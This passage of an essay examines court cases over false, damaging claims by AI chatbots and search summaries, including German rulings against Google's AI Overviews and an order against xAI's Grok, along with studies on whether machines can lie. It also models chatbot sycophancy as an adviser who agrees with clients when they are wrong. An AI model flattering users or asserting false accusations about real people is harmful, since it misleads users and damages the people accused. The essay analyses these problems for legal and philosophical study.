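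Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot itself. He says it admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having an engineered bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was calling its AI a habitual source of falsehoods while asking the court to believe it. Adams declined to throw the admissions out before anyone had investigated them. Language models can produce precise numbers without access to a count, so the figure's precision doesn't show that the chatbot had one. The figure is evidence only if the chatbot would have given a different number had the true number been different. Google's records, if they exist, would be a much better source.

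In the United States, Section 230 protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that it would not protect an AI company whose program itself composed a false accusation.

### Google's own words in Germany

German courts have considered a similar question about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study which found that these summaries regularly give incorrect information and make statements that their cited sources don't support. The two faults can occur separately, because an unsupported statement may still be true.

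In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam" got an AI overview that began with "Yes" and said the firm was known for dubious business practices. It also described subscription traps and frequent name changes. The system had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the linked pages connected the publisher to them. On May 28 a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a related firm.

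The court treated the overview as Google's own statement. The text summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words, and it contained claims that appeared in none of them. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that readers' ability to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

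The plaintiffs in this case and in Walters sought different remedies, which helps explain why the rulings seem opposed. Walters sought damages, for which he had to prove fault. The publishers sought an order to stop, which German law allowed without proof that Google was at fault. A company can therefore be responsible for removing a falsehood even if it took reasonable care to avoid it.

The Munich court also applied the established German rule that a statement means what an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand by it, whatever the speaker intended. A court can therefore call an overview false without deciding whether the AI intended anything. The rule doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because readers who supply the meaning themselves can still conclude that an honest publisher runs scams.

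By the time of the judgment, similar searches produced overviews with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Despite this improvement, the publishers could still get their court order because Google had not formally promised to stop.

Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes a September 2026 case in which a court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning. Google's AI Mode had attributed a doctor's departure from his post to criminal proceedings that were real but involved another man. The doctor had sent Google a detailed explanation, but Google had said it would take no action. The court issued its order without hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

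A Hamburg court barred xAI from spreading a false statement through the X account of its chatbot Grok, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. The statement was that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports. In a trademark case, however, a Berlin court treated Google's AI Overviews as a new format for search results and not as Google's own speech. The overview in that case had accurately repeated other sites, so the court did not have to rule on an invented claim.

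Google settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to consider the question in an appeal from Hamm, where another court found a similar duty under unfair-competition law. He thinks the German rulings are converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what its system tells the public. This fits Leighton's view of who is responsible for a chatbot's commitments.

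### Whether people say that a machine lies

Ordinary people seem more willing than courts to blame the machine. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer gave participants short stories in which either a person or a robot deceived someone. Participants were about equally willing to say that the robot and the person had lied and had meant to deceive, and they blamed the two to a similar extent.

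Michael Stuart and Kneer asked 513 people about a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The participants again judged all three similarly. The researchers thought people might credit the robot with knowledge only as a figure of speech, so they let participants say that it "knew", in quotation marks. Participants were generally unwilling to use this weaker description instead.

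In another experiment by Kneer and Stuart, 347 people read about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. They blamed it more if they thought it had been reckless, and they were more willing to call it reckless if it seemed more sophisticated. Greater sophistication also appeared to shift blame away from the human user. If people react the same way to chatbots, a company could escape some criticism by making its product seem more like a person.

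These experiments use invented stories, and a reader's reaction to a story may differ from a user's reaction to a real error. They also measure how people use words such as "lie" and "know". People could apply those words to robots because robots meet the ordinary standard for lying, or because words for human behavior are the easiest way to describe anything that talks. Even if all the participants agreed, their answers would not show what a trained network represents.

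### Treating a chatbot as a witness

Users have to decide whether to believe a chatbot while philosophers still disagree about its mind. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, meaning people who pass on knowledge by telling others. Most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which Bell presumes current systems lack. Some philosophers have responded by revising the definitions or inventing new terms such as "AI-testimony". Bell thinks this helps little with practical questions, such as when to trust an AI system over one's own judgement or which of two conflicting systems to believe.

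The proposal relies on the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of how scientists use models. A scientist can treat a gas as a collection of billiard balls without thinking that the molecules are brightly coloured. Likewise, someone can compare a chatbot with a human adviser in relevant respects they share, such as having a track record, and ignore the comparison where they differ. One difference is that a doctor's fear of losing her licence is a reason to trust her advice, and this reason doesn't apply to a medical chatbot.

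The model is useful for thinking about sycophancy. Suppose an adviser agrees with clients 95% of the time when they are right and 10% of the time when they are wrong. A client who starts out 50% sure of something should be about 90% sure after the adviser agrees. If the adviser instead agrees 80% of the time when clients are wrong, the client should be only about 54% sure. The calculation is the same for a human flatterer and a chatbot, and it doesn't depend on whether either believes what it says.

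Bell would accept AI systems as literal testifiers if they turned out to have the right mental states. Until then, the model helps people decide how much to rely on an answer but doesn't settle who should be held responsible for a false one. A human witness who is wrong can apologise, lose their reputation or pay damages. Someone else has to do these things for a chatbot, and the courts have looked to the company that runs it.

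The court's reasons for ordering Google to stop do not depend on what happens inside the system. If Google had produced the Munich overview from a lookup table like Ned Block's, readers would have understood the words the same way, the publishers would have suffered the same harm, and the court would have had the same reasons for its order. The order would have been equally appropriate if training had given some state in Google's model the function of matching the facts about publishers, and that state had failed to match them. To find out which description fits the real system, an investigator would need to know how Google trained it and which internal states led to the false claim. The publishers did not have to prove either.
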